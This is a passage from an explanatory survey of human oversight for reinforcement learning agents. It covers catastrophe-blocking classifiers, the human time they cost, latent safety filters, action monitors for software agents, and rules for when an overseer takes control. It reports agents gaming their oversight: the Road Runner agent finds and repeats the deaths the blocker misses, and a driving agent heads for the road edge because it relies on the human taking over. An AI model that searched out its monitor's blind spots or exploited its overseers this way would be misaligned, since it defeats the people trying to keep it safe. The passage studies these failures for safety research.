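In a shorter 2018 version of the paper, Saunders and colleagues report that labelling about 40,000 frames of Space Invaders took four hours. They estimate that a person would have needed 125 hours to supervise all 5 million frames of training. At the same labelling rate, 5 million frames would take 500 hours. The 125-hour estimate would be right if the 5 million includes every frame of the game, since this agent chose an action only on every fourth frame. By either figure, the blocker did more than 96% of the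 supervising. The shorter version omits Road Runner, the game in which the method only partly worked.

### Why penalties were not enough

Two things could explain why the penalized agents kept causing catastrophes. They chose their actions at random according to learned probabilities, so they might have picked a bad one by chance. Or further training might have erased what they had learned about the penalty. To test these explanations, Saunders and colleagues switched off the randomness and the learning separately, and counted how often the Pong agent attempted a catastrophe while the blocker protected it. The table gives the attempts per episode.

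| How the agent chooses | Learning continues | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, by learned probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing only the randomness made attempts more frequent, from one every 83 episodes to one every 13. Switching off only the learning cut attempts by three quarters, and with both changes there were none. Saunders and colleagues concluded that the main cause was catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose what they learned earlier as they learn new things. Once an agent avoids the bottom of the screen, its new experience no longer includes penalties for going there. Later updates can then undo what it learned, and the agent has to try the action again to relearn it. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it assigned to a catastrophic action varied between one in a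 billion and three in ten.

The blocker doesn't have this problem because it stops learning when it takes over. But it has to stay in place for as long as the agent keeps learning, and it has to be extremely reliable. The trained Pong agent attempted a catastrophe about once every 100,000 frames, or about 100 times in 10 million frames. A blocker that missed 1% of those attempts would let one through on average.

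### How an agent finds the blocker's errors

In Road Runner, an agent can score more by letting the bird die at the right moment, because it then repeats part of the first level, where it earns more points than it would on the second. Agents without a blocker often discover this trick. An early version of the blocker kept deaths rare for most of the first 16 million frames, but then the death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. The agent had learned to run along the top edge of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The bird rarely appears in that position, which is presumably why the blocker failed to recognize the danger.

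The agent defeated the blocker without knowing anything about it. Random exploration produced many kinds of death, and the blocker stopped the ones it recognized. Any death that got through earned extra points, so the agent repeated it. In this way, reinforcement learning searches for the blocker's errors and can make a rare one frequent. A blocker that catches 99.9% of the deaths in a test set offers little protection if the agent can reliably produce the kind it misses.

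Saunders and colleagues then went through the 20,000 labelled frames, spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes and retrained the blocker. The average death rate dropped from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. They also suggest bringing the person back to oversee the agent again when it starts to visit new kinds of states. This should help, but nobody can predict how many times an agent will need it.

### The price of one dangerous example

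The 120 catastrophic examples for the Pong blocker took about 4.4 hours to collect, by the formula time per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed. The new agent kept entering the forbidden zone, so the overseer had to watch for only 133 seconds per example. After about 200,000 frames, the agent had learned to avoid the zone, and only one observation in 100,000 was catastrophic. At that rate, a single example takes 22 hours. If the researchers had begun with an agent that already avoided the zone this well, perhaps one trained on a similar game, the 120 examples would have taken 111 days of nonstop watching.

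The safer an agent already is, the more human time it takes to train a blocker for it, because the blocker learns from the mistakes that the agent attempts. The overseer's blocks and penalties also teach the agent to stop attempting them. A more efficient learning algorithm can even increase the human time, because the agent stops sooner and the overseer has less time to collect examples. A careful agent may still need a blocker, because it could forget what it has learned or fail to apply it in a new environment.

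In Space Invaders, the agent starts each game on the left. Within the first few hours, after the human blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it began staying to the left of that barrier, where it could fire without a penalty. For many episodes it never went under the other two barriers. Saunders and colleagues estimated that collecting examples for all three would take 70 hours. They avoided this by starting some episodes in the centre and some on the right. This works only if someone knows where the dangers are and can put the agent next to them.

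Their most pessimistic estimate is for Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms in which the player can die by walking off a ledge. They assumed that every such death is a catastrophe and that the algorithms of the time might take 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges. They wrote that overseeing that many frames would take at least a year. This figure is checked in the table below.

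| Case | Observations | Seconds for each | Nonstop watching | Eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong with a new agent | 19,920 | 0.8 | 4.4 hours | 0.6 |
| Pong with a careful agent | 12 million | 0.8 | 111 days | 333 |
| Montezuma's Revenge at the Pong speed | 100 million | 0.8 | 926 days | 2,778 |
| Montezuma's Revenge at top human speed | 100 million | 0.1 | 116 days | 347 |

Oversight would take about a year if the overseer judged every frame in 0.1 seconds, which Saunders and colleagues treat as the human limit, and worked eight hours every day. At the speed measured in Pong, it would take more than seven years on the same schedule.

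The weak point is the figure of 100 million frames, because that is how long the agent needs to explore the game, and the blocker may need far fewer labels. Suppose there are 20 rooms with ledges and the overseer watches 20,000 frames in each, as many as in the entire Pong experiment. That comes to 400,000 frames, or 89 hours at 0.8 seconds each. The overseer has to watch the other 99.6 million frames only because nobody knows when the agent will enter a new room.

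Saunders and colleagues suggest using a detector of unfamiliar states to call the overseer back when the agent reaches one. In some environments the overseer wouldn't have to be on hand, because the system could block any doubtful action and send it to a person to judge later. Either approach could cut the estimate from years to weeks, but if the detector missed one new kind of ledge, it wouldn't call the overseer when needed.

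### Agents that look ahead

An agent with a model of its environment can predict that some actions are dangerous without trying them, so it might need less supervision. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues, 2019) tests this in two small grid worlds, one with fire and one with water. The agent first learns to predict the result of each action, then plans by generating random sequences of actions and taking the first step of the sequence with the highest predicted reward. Its successful runs serve as examples for an ordinary reinforcement learner. A person blocks dangerous moves for up to 1,000 steps before a blocker takes over.

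In the water world, 1,000 human-labelled steps gave a blocker with 89% accuracy, compared with 78% for a blocker trained on data from an ordinary agent. With 2,000 steps, the figures were 100% and 86%. Nearly all of this gain came from fewer false alarms. The methods hardly differed in recall, the share of dangerous moves that the blocker catches, which is the measure that matters for safety. In the table by Prakash and colleagues, recall averages 98% for their method and 98.5% for the alternative, although they write that their method has the higher average.

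The complete system reduced catastrophes during training from 54 to 7 in the fire world and from 157 to 22 in the water world, compared with an ordinary learner that also had a blocker. The 22 catastrophes happened even though the blocker with 1,000 labelled steps had missed nothing in its test, probably because the agent later reached situations unlike the test data. We also can't learn much about human time from worlds this small. The fire world has 16 squares and four possible moves, so a person could cover every case with 64 answers.

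Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Look Before You Leap*, studied catastrophes that nobody can avert at the last moment. Before each action, their agent uses a learned model to predict the next several states, and four blockers check those states. If they predict a catastrophe, a planner takes over early. In one task, a puck moves at up to 0.025 units per step but can change its speed by only 0.002 per step, so it needs up to 13 steps to stop. The 2017 scheme, which checks only the next action, protected a puck that could stop at once but failed with this one. Looking ahead prevented almost all catastrophes with both pucks. The user has to choose how far ahead the agent looks, which requires some knowledge of how quickly dangers develop.

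Human labeling took about three hours for the simpler tasks and five for a simulated four-legged robot. It was quick because the person only had to mark whether the agent was touching an obstacle or crossing a boundary. Each label took about 0.1 seconds, so three hours were enough for 108,000 labels. Xu and colleagues also deliberately made catastrophes more frequent. They started some episodes next to the obstacle and hid the penalty for hitting it, so that the agent wouldn't learn to stay away. This is a good way to reduce labeling time in a simulator, but a real robot trained like this would crash repeatedly unless someone stopped it each time.

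### Asking a parent

Frye and Feige (2019), in *PARENTING*, train the agent's policy directly on the overseer's answers instead of training a separate blocker. In unfamiliar surroundings, their agent pauses and proposes two actions. The overseer, whom they call the parent, picks one, says either is fine or rejects both. If the agent has already asked $f$ times in the same surroundings, it asks again with probability $p^f$, so it always asks the first time. After two queries, it asks again with probability 25% if $p$ is 0.5 and 98% if $p$ is 0.99.

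Frye and Feige ran each version of the agent 1,000 times in a grid world with water. An ordinary reinforcement learner drowned about 2,300 times on average before it found the best policy. With $p = 0.5$, the agent drowned 15 times and used 25 of these queries, plus 6 in which the parent compared recordings of its past behaviour. With $p = 0.99$, it drowned 0.6 times and used 49 queries. Nobody had to watch between queries, so the method needed much less human supervision than the 2017 scheme.

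The count stops when the agent has learned the best policy, but the cautious agent keeps asking after that. Even if all 49 queries had been about the same surroundings, it would still ask 61% of the time in those surroundings. Learning to outperform the parent takes far more help. In a plant-watering task, the agent clearly outperformed its parent, but it needed 1,000 comparisons for each of four recording lengths.

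The parent in these experiments was a program that knew the value of every action and never made a mistake. The agent could measure familiarity exactly, by counting its queries for each arrangement of the four neighbouring squares. A robot with cameras would have to learn to measure familiarity and might make errors. It would also have to present its options in a form a person can judge, such as a video forecast.

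### Intervention by a known backup policy

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) replaces the overseer with a backup policy, such as a controller that brakes the robot. The paper's algorithm, SAILR, estimates the risk of taking the proposed action and then switching to the backup policy, and subtracts the risk of switching immediately. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the backup policy takes over. The learner treats this as the end of the episode and receives a penalty, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can learn to avoid interventions.

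SAILR comes with a guarantee for the time after training, when the backup policy is gone. Suppose that each step earns between zero and one point, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and the learned policy is within $\epsilon$ points of the best possible in the task with penalties. If the risk estimates are never too low and the threshold is zero, the learned policy's risk exceeds the estimate for the backup policy by at most $\epsilon$. (This risk is a discounted average over all lengths of run.) Its total reward falls short of that of any other policy by at most

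$$\frac{2P}{1-\gamma}+\epsilon$$

where $P$ is the probability, averaged in the same way, that the other policy would have triggered an intervention. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the largest possible total is 100 points, and a $P$ of 1% costs at most two of them. The safety condition is much harder to meet. To keep the added risk below 1%, the learned policy must come within 0.01 points of the best possible total, which is one ten-thousandth of the maximum. A larger penalty relaxes this condition but weakens the guarantee on reward.

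In simulations, SAILR caused far fewer safety violations during training than methods that build the safety limit into the learning problem. One simple intervention rule for a running robot prevented all violations in training, but the robot was consistently unsafe once the rule was removed. Wagener and colleagues suspect that the rule left no permitted action in some states, so the agent couldn't learn to avoid interventions there by choosing better actions.

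The guarantee is compatible with the forgetting in Pong because SAILR's agent stops learning before it has to work alone. The method needs no human labels, but someone must specify which states are unsafe and supply a backup policy that is reliably safe from the starting state. Braking is such a policy for a slow robot, but a backup is harder to think of for a robot that has already tipped over a bag, or for a program that writes messages.

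### Blockers in learned world models

In recent robotics research, a common kind of learned blocker is the latent safety filter. It relies on a world model, a neural network that compresses camera images into a code and predicts how each action will change that code. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, used one to keep a robot arm from spilling candy out of an open bag. They labelled recorded images by hand, and a classifier $\ell$ learned to give a negative score to the code $z$ of any image that showed a spill. From these scores, an algorithm approximates the safety value

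$$V(z)=\min\left\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\right\}$$

where $z'$ is the predicted code after action $a$. $V$ is the lowest score that the robot will pass through if it does its best to stay safe. A negative value means that a spill is now unavoidable, even if the candy is still in the bag. If an action would bring the value too close to zero, the filter substitutes a safer one. A person has to label only visible spills, and the calculation works backwards from them to the last moment at which the robot could have prevented one.

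Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,300 runs, of which 1,000 were random movements, 150 were careful lifts and 150 were deliberate spills. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, recorded 720 runs with a tower of Jenga blocks, including 90 failures. About one run in eight or nine was a failure, whereas a careful Pong agent produces one catastrophic observation in 100,000. The number of failures in each study is similar to the 120 examples in Pong, though a single run contains many images. These methods save human time mainly because failures are no longer rare in the data.

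Trained blockers are not reliable enough to prevent every catastrophe. In 15 trials with a badly trained policy, Nakamura and colleagues' filter reduced the number of runs with a spill from 11 to 4. Most of the remaining spills were small.

A world model can be wrong about situations it has no data on. In an example from Seo and colleagues, the model predicted that a car driving into an unfamiliar danger zone would suddenly reappear somewhere safe. Their filter compares the predictions of several networks and treats strong disagreement as a failure.

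They tested their filter on a simulated robot that pulls the middle block out of a stack. Without a filter, 41% of attempts failed. The earlier type of filter lowered this to 30%, and their filter lowered it to 20%. But their filter overrode 38% of the robot's actions, compared with 7% for the earlier type, and 8% of attempts ran out of time, compared with 1%. With a filter trained only on successful runs, 28% of attempts failed.

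*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (November 2026) still describes these filters as not fully reliable. It compares designs that use safety labels to train a classifier on top of a finished world model, to help train the world model itself, or to train a separate network. The choice affects what more labels can achieve, because a classifier that receives only the world model's latent code cannot recover a safety detail that the code leaves out.

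Other methods try to make more use of existing data. While the robot is running, the filter in *AnySafe* (2025) accepts an image of an outcome to avoid, so a new rule may need one image instead of a new set of labels. *SafeDojo* (2026) moves the robot's trial and error into a learned video model, where failures cause no physical damage. On a simulated benchmark, this raised the share of tasks completed safely by 8.25 percentage points over the strongest alternative.

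Blockers also exist for software agents. The monitor in *StepSafe* (2026) judges each action before the agent carries it out. It trains on recorded runs, replaying each one eight times, and is rewarded for stopping an unsafe action only if it does so before the harm occurs. It can therefore learn from the same recorded incident many times without anyone watching live. However, the agent in a recording can't react to being blocked, so replays alone don't expose the monitor to the kind of search that defeated the early blocker in Road Runner.

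### Whether the 2017 estimate still holds

The formula is still correct for an overseer who watches a live agent and waits for it to attempt a catastrophe. The 111-day figure doesn't apply if people can easily stage failures, as with spilled candy, or if they have records of past ones. Warehouse staff could train a blocker by pushing an old robot off the loading dock a hundred times, but to train one on collisions between robots and people, they would need dummies, a simulator or a world model that predicts such collisions correctly. Otherwise they would have to wait for rare near misses.

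Supervision also still takes a lot of human attention. Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, call the need for constant vigilance the bottleneck in training robots with human help. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) adds that the number of takeovers can fall while the total work of oversight grows, because people spend more time on demonstrations, labels, audits and maintaining automatic checkers. The 2017 formula counts only the time spent watching and labelling. It leaves out the 20 minutes of corrections in Road Runner and would also leave out the work of spilling a bag of candy 150 times.

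## Simulation experiments on when to spend a limited budget

An overseer who can help only a limited number of times has to choose when to help. Researchers have mostly studied this choice in simulation, where they can train the same learner many times with the same number of interventions and change only the rule for when to intervene. Some of these experiments used people as overseers, but many used a program.

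### Advice on a budget

In *Teaching on a Budget*, Torrey and Taylor (2013) had one program teach another. The teacher had already mastered a game and could tell the student which action to take, but only a fixed number of times. The budget was 1,000 pieces of advice in Pac-Man, where the player eats pellets in a maze while four ghosts chase it. It was 100 in Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Both budgets are smaller than the number of steps in one well-played episode, and the students trained for a hundred episodes or more.

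The study compared four rules:

- **Early advising:** the teacher spends the whole budget on the first states the student meets.
- **Importance advising:** the teacher speaks up only when a lot depends on the choice.
- **Mistake correcting:** the student announces each action, and the teacher advises only if the state is important and the action is wrong.
- **Predictive advising:** the teacher does the same but guesses the student's action from its past behaviour.

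The importance of a state $s$ is the gap between the values of the best and the worst action there:

$$I(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the teacher's estimate of the total reward that will follow action $a$. For the warehouse robot, the values might look like this:

| State | Best action | Worst action | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty aisle | 50 | 48 | 2 |
| Fork between a short and a long route | 50 | 40 | 10 |
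| Edge of the loading dock | 50 | 0 | 50 |

A teacher with a threshold of 20 would save all its advice for the edge of the dock, but that advice is wasted if the robot already turns away from the edge. Mistake correcting avoids this waste, as long as the student can announce its actions in advance, as it does in the blocking scheme of Saunders and colleagues.

In Pac-Man, mistake correcting worked best or tied for best, and importance advising was usually slightly better than early advising. The differences were clearest for students that saw the game through seven carefully designed features. These students gained nothing measurable from 1,000 pieces of early advice, but they learned significantly faster when the teacher used the same 1,000 to correct mistakes. The best mistake-correcting teacher spread its advice over 100 episodes. Students with a cruder view of the game had a simpler policy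 to learn and benefited a lot from early advice. Their best teachers used most of the budget in the first ten episodes.

Predictive advising depends on how accurately the teacher predicts the student's actions. In one Pac-Man experiment, where the teacher's predictions were 79% accurate, it performed as well as mistake correcting. When the teacher and student used different features to represent the game and accuracy fell to 61%, it did slightly worse than importance advising.

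The budget doesn't count the advice used to find the right threshold. Torrey and Taylor tried ten thresholds for each pair of teacher and student and reported the best one, averaging at least 30 training runs for each learning curve. With 30 runs per threshold and 1,000 pieces of advice per run, the search takes up to 300,000 pieces of advice for each pair, which a program can give but a person can't.

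The budget also doesn't count the teacher's attention, though a teacher has to look at a state to judge its importance. *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training*, a follow-up study written with human teachers in mind, measured attention separately from advice. It proposed that teacher and student share the decision about when to give advice, so that the teacher doesn't have to watch constantly. The choice of teacher matters too. In separate Pac-Man experiments, *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas, 2017) found that the variability of a teacher's scores relative to their average helps to predict how good its advice will be.

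### Rules for switching control

Advice covers one step, but a takeover lasts until someone ends it. A gate is a rule for when control passes to the overseer and when it returns to the robot. Researchers developed four well-known gates between 2016 and 2021.

**Human judgement.** In HG-DAgger, the overseer makes both decisions. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) objected that the original DAgger makes people label actions without being fully in control. The vehicle then seems to respond late, which probably makes the labels worse.

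**Predicted error.** *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2016) introduced SafeDAgger, in which a classifier predicts whether the robot's action would differ from the overseer's by more than a threshold. The overseer has control whenever the classifier predicts a difference that large, so control can switch rapidly when the difference is close to the threshold.

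LazyDAgger reduces this switching by using two thresholds. The overseer takes over when the predicted difference between the robot's action and theirs exceeds the first threshold. Once the overseer is acting, the robot can measure the actual difference, and it gets control back only when that difference is below a much lower second threshold (a quarter of the first in one experiment). In simulations of three tasks, *LazyDAgger* reported an average of 60% fewer switches than with SafeDAgger.

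**Novelty and risk.** A gripper can stray from the overseer's path through empty air without harm, but a tiny deviation can ruin an attempt to thread a ring over a peg. ThriftyDAgger therefore estimates the probability that the robot will complete the task, with later success counting slightly less, and defines risk as one minus this estimate. It measures novelty by how much the proposed next action varies across five networks trained on different samples of the overseer's data. The robot asks for help when either number exceeds its threshold, which is set so that only a chosen share of the states it has visited score higher. It gets control back when its action is close to the overseer's and its risk is below the median.

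Hoque and colleagues tested all four gates on the ring-threading task, with a person controlling the simulated robot from a keyboard. Each method started with the same 30 demonstrations and then ran for 10,000 steps. The table leaves out these demonstrations. Its last column gives the trained robot's success rate when it works alone.

| Gate | Takeovers | Steps under human control | Average length of a takeover | Success alone |
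|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 334 | 1,540 | 5 steps | 24% |
| LazyDAgger | 82 | 996 | 12 steps | 48% |
| HG-DAgger | 124 | 1,705 | 14 steps | 57% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 84 | 4,153 | 49 steps | 73% |

SafeDAgger succeeded 24% of the time after 334 takeovers. Behaviour cloning from 45 demonstrations had the same success rate, so the takeovers helped no more than 15 extra demonstrations did. LazyDAgger doubled SafeDAgger's success rate with a quarter as many takeovers and fewer human steps.

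ThriftyDAgger had the best result but used by far the most human control. Its 84 requests were 0.84% of all steps, close to the target of 1%. However, the person controlled 42% of the steps, because the target limits how often the robot asks for help, not how long each takeover lasts.

The extra data may explain part of ThriftyDAgger's lead, since the four gates were never compared at equal numbers of human steps. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because a version of ThriftyDAgger without the novelty test used 2,555 human steps, more than HG-DAgger, and succeeded only 49% of the time. On a second task, stacking blocks, ThriftyDAgger succeeded 52% of the time after 4,196 human steps and HG-DAgger 56% after 2,858, so the automatic gate isn't always better than a person's judgement.

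On the ring task, ThriftyDAgger needed 40 fewer takeovers than HG-DAgger but 2,448 more human steps. If time spent watching is not counted, ThriftyDAgger therefore takes less of the person's time only when each switch takes longer than 61 steps. If watching is counted, HG-DAgger occupied the person for all 10,000 steps, while ThriftyDAgger did so for 4,153 steps plus the time lost in switching.

The study with the card-matching game, in which ten people each supervised three simulated robots, included these costs. The averages below are for 350 time steps with each gate.

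| Gate | Takeovers | Human actions | Tasks completed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | No game |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

Here ThriftyDAgger was best on every measure. With HG-DAgger, people controlled a robot for 533 seconds but had to pay attention for all 793 seconds of the session, which was longer because drawing three camera views slowed the simulation. With ThriftyDAgger, they controlled a robot for 365 of 626 seconds. This was still 58% of their time, so one person couldn't have supervised many more robots at this stage of training.

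### Asking for a reset

In *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022), the agent learns to recognize states it can't leave by itself, such as when a robot has knocked its only peg off the table. It asks a person to reset the environment only after it concludes that it is stuck. The paper calls these states irreversible, but they aren't traps in the sense used in the theorems, since the person can undo the damage. A separate penalty teaches the agent to avoid these states by making every action that leads into one look worse than any action that doesn't.

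To learn what being stuck looks like, the agent needs labelled examples. Earlier methods required a label for every state, but Xie and colleagues noticed that a few labels are enough for a whole run. If the agent is stuck at one step, it is stuck at every later step until the reset. If it isn't stuck, it wasn't stuck at any earlier step either. The labelling scheme therefore works like a search for a page in a book:

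1. The person looks at the middle state of the run and judges whether the agent could still recover from it.
2. If so, the agent got stuck in the second half or not at all. If not, it was already stuck by the middle.
3. The person repeats this with the half that contains the turning point until only one step is left.

A run of 1,000 steps needs about ten labels, and a run of 1,000,000 needs about twenty. The person gives them all at once, during the reset. The method used the following amounts of help in four simulated tasks:

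| Task | How the agent gets stuck | Labels | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | It falls into a trench | 3,260 | Every 500 steps |
| Moving a mug | It drops the mug out of reach | 1,021 | 80 |
| Inserting a peg | The peg falls off the table | 2,083 | 124 |
| Running | It flips onto its back | 8,748 | About 750 |

In the mug and peg tasks, the agent needed a reset about once every 25,000 steps, and its requests became rarer as it learned. In the running task, an agent with a label for each of its 3 million steps needed about as many resets as the one with 8,748 labels. Even the smaller label counts may be higher than necessary, because in a further maze experiment, requesting a label only when the classifier's prediction was uncertain lowered the number of labels from about 3,000 to under 100 without much effect on success.

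The label counts don't include all the help the agents received. For example, the agent in the mug task started with 100 demonstrations and 1,000 examples of irreversible states. When an agent concluded that it was stuck, it acted at random for up to 500 steps before the reset to collect more examples. This improved learning in the maze, but it would be a bad idea for a real robot that had fallen somewhere hazardous, such as beside a loading dock.

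The search is also sensitive to wrong labels, because one wrong label for the middle state sends it into the wrong half. Xie and colleagues tested this in the maze by making 20% of the labels wrong in certain areas. The agent requested labels for ten neighbouring states each time and took the majority answer, which requires up to ten times as many labels. It reached the goal 60% of the time when the errors made trenches look harmless, and 80% of the time when they made safe areas look like trenches.

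A more basic weakness is that nobody monitors the agent, so if it gets stuck in a way its classifier wasn't trained to recognize, it may not call for help and can waste a long time. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen when the agent doesn't encounter irreversible states until late in training.

### Copilot driving

*Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) describes a copilot method called HACO. Throughout training, a person sat at a steering wheel with pedals, watched a simulated car learn to drive through traffic, and took over whenever it seemed to be heading for trouble. The main experiment consisted of three runs, each with one participant.

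A run lasted about 50 minutes and 30,000 steps, of which the person controlled 8,316 on average, or 28%. At ten steps a second, that is 14 minutes of driving and 36 minutes of watching. The trained car then drove alone on 50 new maps:

| Learner | Training steps | Safety violations in training | Success alone | Safety violations per test episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACO | 30,000 | 30 | 83% | 0.79 |
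| Best reinforcement learner without a person | 1,000,000 | About 2,760 | 82% | 0.73 |
| Human driver | None | None | 98% | 0.16 |

The reinforcement learner had about 90 times as many violations in training as HACO, mainly because it trained for 33 times as long. Per thousand steps, there was 1.0 violation with the person and 2.8 without. This comparison somewhat understates the person's contribution, because the reinforcement learner's average includes the period after it had learned to drive well. After training, HACO's car was no safer than the reinforcement learner's, and both had more than four times as many violations as the human driver.

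HACO learns from takeovers in two ways. It gives a higher value to what the person did than to what the car was about to do, and it penalizes the car for making the person take over. The penalty depends on how much the car's action $a$ differs in direction from the person's action $a_h$:

$$C=1-\frac{a\cdot a_h}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert a_h\rVert}$$

The penalty is zero if both actions point the same way and two if they are opposite. The car receives it only on the first step of each takeover.

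Changing this penalty greatly changed the car's behavior. Without any penalty, the car headed straight for the edge of the road, because it had learned that the person would take over and drive well. It never reached its destination alone. With a fixed penalty for every takeover, the car learned not to move. People react late, so the car may already be correcting its mistake when the takeover begins, and a fixed penalty then punishes the correction. With the formula above, the penalty for a correction is small because the correction resembles what the person does.

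The timing of takeovers also affected HACO's success rate, which dropped from 83% to 40% when the person intervened less often but for longer. LazyDAgger, though, deliberately makes takeovers rarer and longer. One likely reason HACO did worse with such takeovers is that it gets a penalty signal only at the start of each one, so fewer takeovers mean fewer signals. Some of these variants were run only once, so the evidence is thin.

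The interventions usually slowed the car down to avoid an accident, so it also learned to drive slowly and to yield too often at intersections.

### Adaptive gates since 2025

A gate that measures only uncertainty can keep requesting help in situations the agent has already mastered. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* proposed a gate, AIM, that learns when an overseer would step in. In states where the overseer has acted, it assigns −1 to the overseer's action, and +1 to the agent's current action if the two differ by more than a set amount. The value of the agent's action in a state therefore falls once the agent has learned what to do there. The method also passes values back to earlier steps, so the agent can request help before it makes a mistake. The agent does so when the value of its next action is in the top 5% of those for its recorded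 states.

The experiments gave every method 2,000 steps of an expert's time. For human-gated methods this included watching, and for robot-gated methods it included only the steps under the expert's control. These are the results for the same driving simulator that HACO used:

| Method | Who decides | Steps under expert control | All training steps | Success alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Expert | 900 | 2,000 | 61% |
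| PVP | Expert | 400 | 2,000 | 62% |
| ThriftyDAgger | Agent | 2,000 | 9,500 | 58% |
| AIM | Agent | 1,900 | 7,700 | 82% |

The expert succeeded 84% of the time. AIM also did best in a small grid world, where it reached 63% with 400 expert steps, compared with ThriftyDAgger's 42% with 2,000.

AIM made better use of the expert's time than the other methods. But if time spent watching didn't count, PVP would look efficient, because it reached 62% with about a fifth as many expert steps as AIM. The comparison also ignores the effort of switching, which would count mainly against the methods that interrupt the expert.

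The biggest doubt about the experiment is that its expert was a neural network. When supervising the first episodes, the expert stepped in whenever its action differed from the agent's by more than a set amount. AIM uses the same test to label its training examples, so the experiment shows that AIM can learn a rule it was designed to represent. People don't follow such a rule, because they let harmless differences pass and sometimes step in when they are nervous. The paper lists the lack of human participants as a limitation.

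*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) tries to get more training signal from each takeover instead of improving the gate. It treats a takeover as evidence that the person prefers their own action to the agent's, and applies this preference to the states the agent was predicted to reach over the next several steps. One correction can then teach the agent about dangers it hasn't reached yet. This assumes the person would make the same correction in those states, which becomes less plausible the further ahead the prediction goes.

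### What scripted overseers leave out

A scripted overseer is a program that stands in for a person. Torrey and Taylor, Xie and colleagues, and the AIM study relied on programs for all their help, while Hoque and colleagues and the HACO study used people. A program gives every method the same quality of help and can take part in hundreds of runs. Each of the three main HACO runs took a person 50 minutes, and participants rested for at least three hours after a session. At that pace, thirty runs, the minimum for one of Torrey and Taylor's learning curves, would take one person 25 hours of supervision and at least 87 hours of rest.

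The rest periods matter because, as Li and colleagues warn, frequent requests can exhaust an overseer and lead to wrong or late responses. Programs don't get tired, so an experiment that uses one as the overseer can't show whether a rule that triggers 2,000 requests would wear people out.

A program also reacts instantly. If a person needs half a second to respond, a car that acts ten times a second takes five more steps before the takeover begins. The HACO car with a fixed penalty learned to stand still because of that delay, which wouldn't have happened with a program that compares the two actions at every step. Even a study with a real person can hide delay. In the ring-threading task, the simulation paused during takeovers until the person pressed a key, so they had unlimited time to think about each move.

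A scripted overseer usually catches every error that its rule covers, too. Li and colleagues proved a bound on the risk in training that shows why this matters. If the person's own actions are always safe, and they fail to stop an unsafe action with a probability of at most $\kappa$ at each step, the expected number of failures is at most

$$\frac{\kappa}{1-\gamma}$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later failures count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a person who misses 0.1% has a bound of 0.1 failures, and one who misses 1% has a bound of one. For a program that never misses, the bound is zero.

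Switching also takes a program no time. If each switch took a person 20 seconds, as in the warehouse example, SafeDAgger's 334 takeovers would add almost two hours to the ring-threading experiment, and ThriftyDAgger's 84 would add 28 minutes.

Monitoring time can be the largest part of a teacher's work that an advice budget leaves out. The best mistake-correcting teacher in Pac-Man gave its 1,000 pieces of advice over 100 episodes of up to 2,000 steps, so it may have checked as many as 200,000 states. At 0.8 seconds per state, the figure from the Pong experiment, a person would watch for up to 44 hours to give about 13 minutes of advice.

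## Robots trained while a person can take over

Training a real robot takes much more of a person's time than training a simulated one, because someone has to correct the robot, put dropped parts back and stay until it has learned. Researchers therefore train each robot only once or a few times. Many build on HIL-SERL, the method Luo, Xu and colleagues used in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) to teach robot arms to assemble computer parts, a shelf and a car dashboard. It is often the baseline for newer methods, such as the one in *ReF-HIL* (2026).

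### How HIL-SERL learns from takeovers

HIL-SERL combines demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and takeovers:

1. The operator steers the robot by hand and records about 200 images of the finished task and 1,000 of the unfinished one. A classifier learns to tell them apart and then supplies the reward, which is one for success and zero otherwise.
2. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations, which go into a demonstration store.
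3. The robot attempts the task, choosing ten actions a second. If it gets stuck or heads for trouble, the operator takes over with a SpaceMouse, a small hand controller.
4. The robot's own steps go into a second store. Steps under human control go into both.
5. Meanwhile, the learner draws half of each training batch from each store, improves the policy and sends it to the robot.

Drawing equally from both stores gives human data extra weight. If the demonstration store holds 4,000 steps and the other holds 32,000, training draws each demonstration step eight times as often as each step in the other store.

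The learner estimates how much reward will follow each action and shifts the policy towards actions with higher estimates, whether the robot or the operator took them. Later reward counts for less, so the robot can become faster than the operator. When it learns to insert a memory card into a motherboard, each step of delay multiplies the value of success by 0.97. The trained robot takes 4.8 seconds on average, and success at that point is worth 0.23. A robot that only imitated the operator takes 8.3 seconds on average, when success is worth 0.08.

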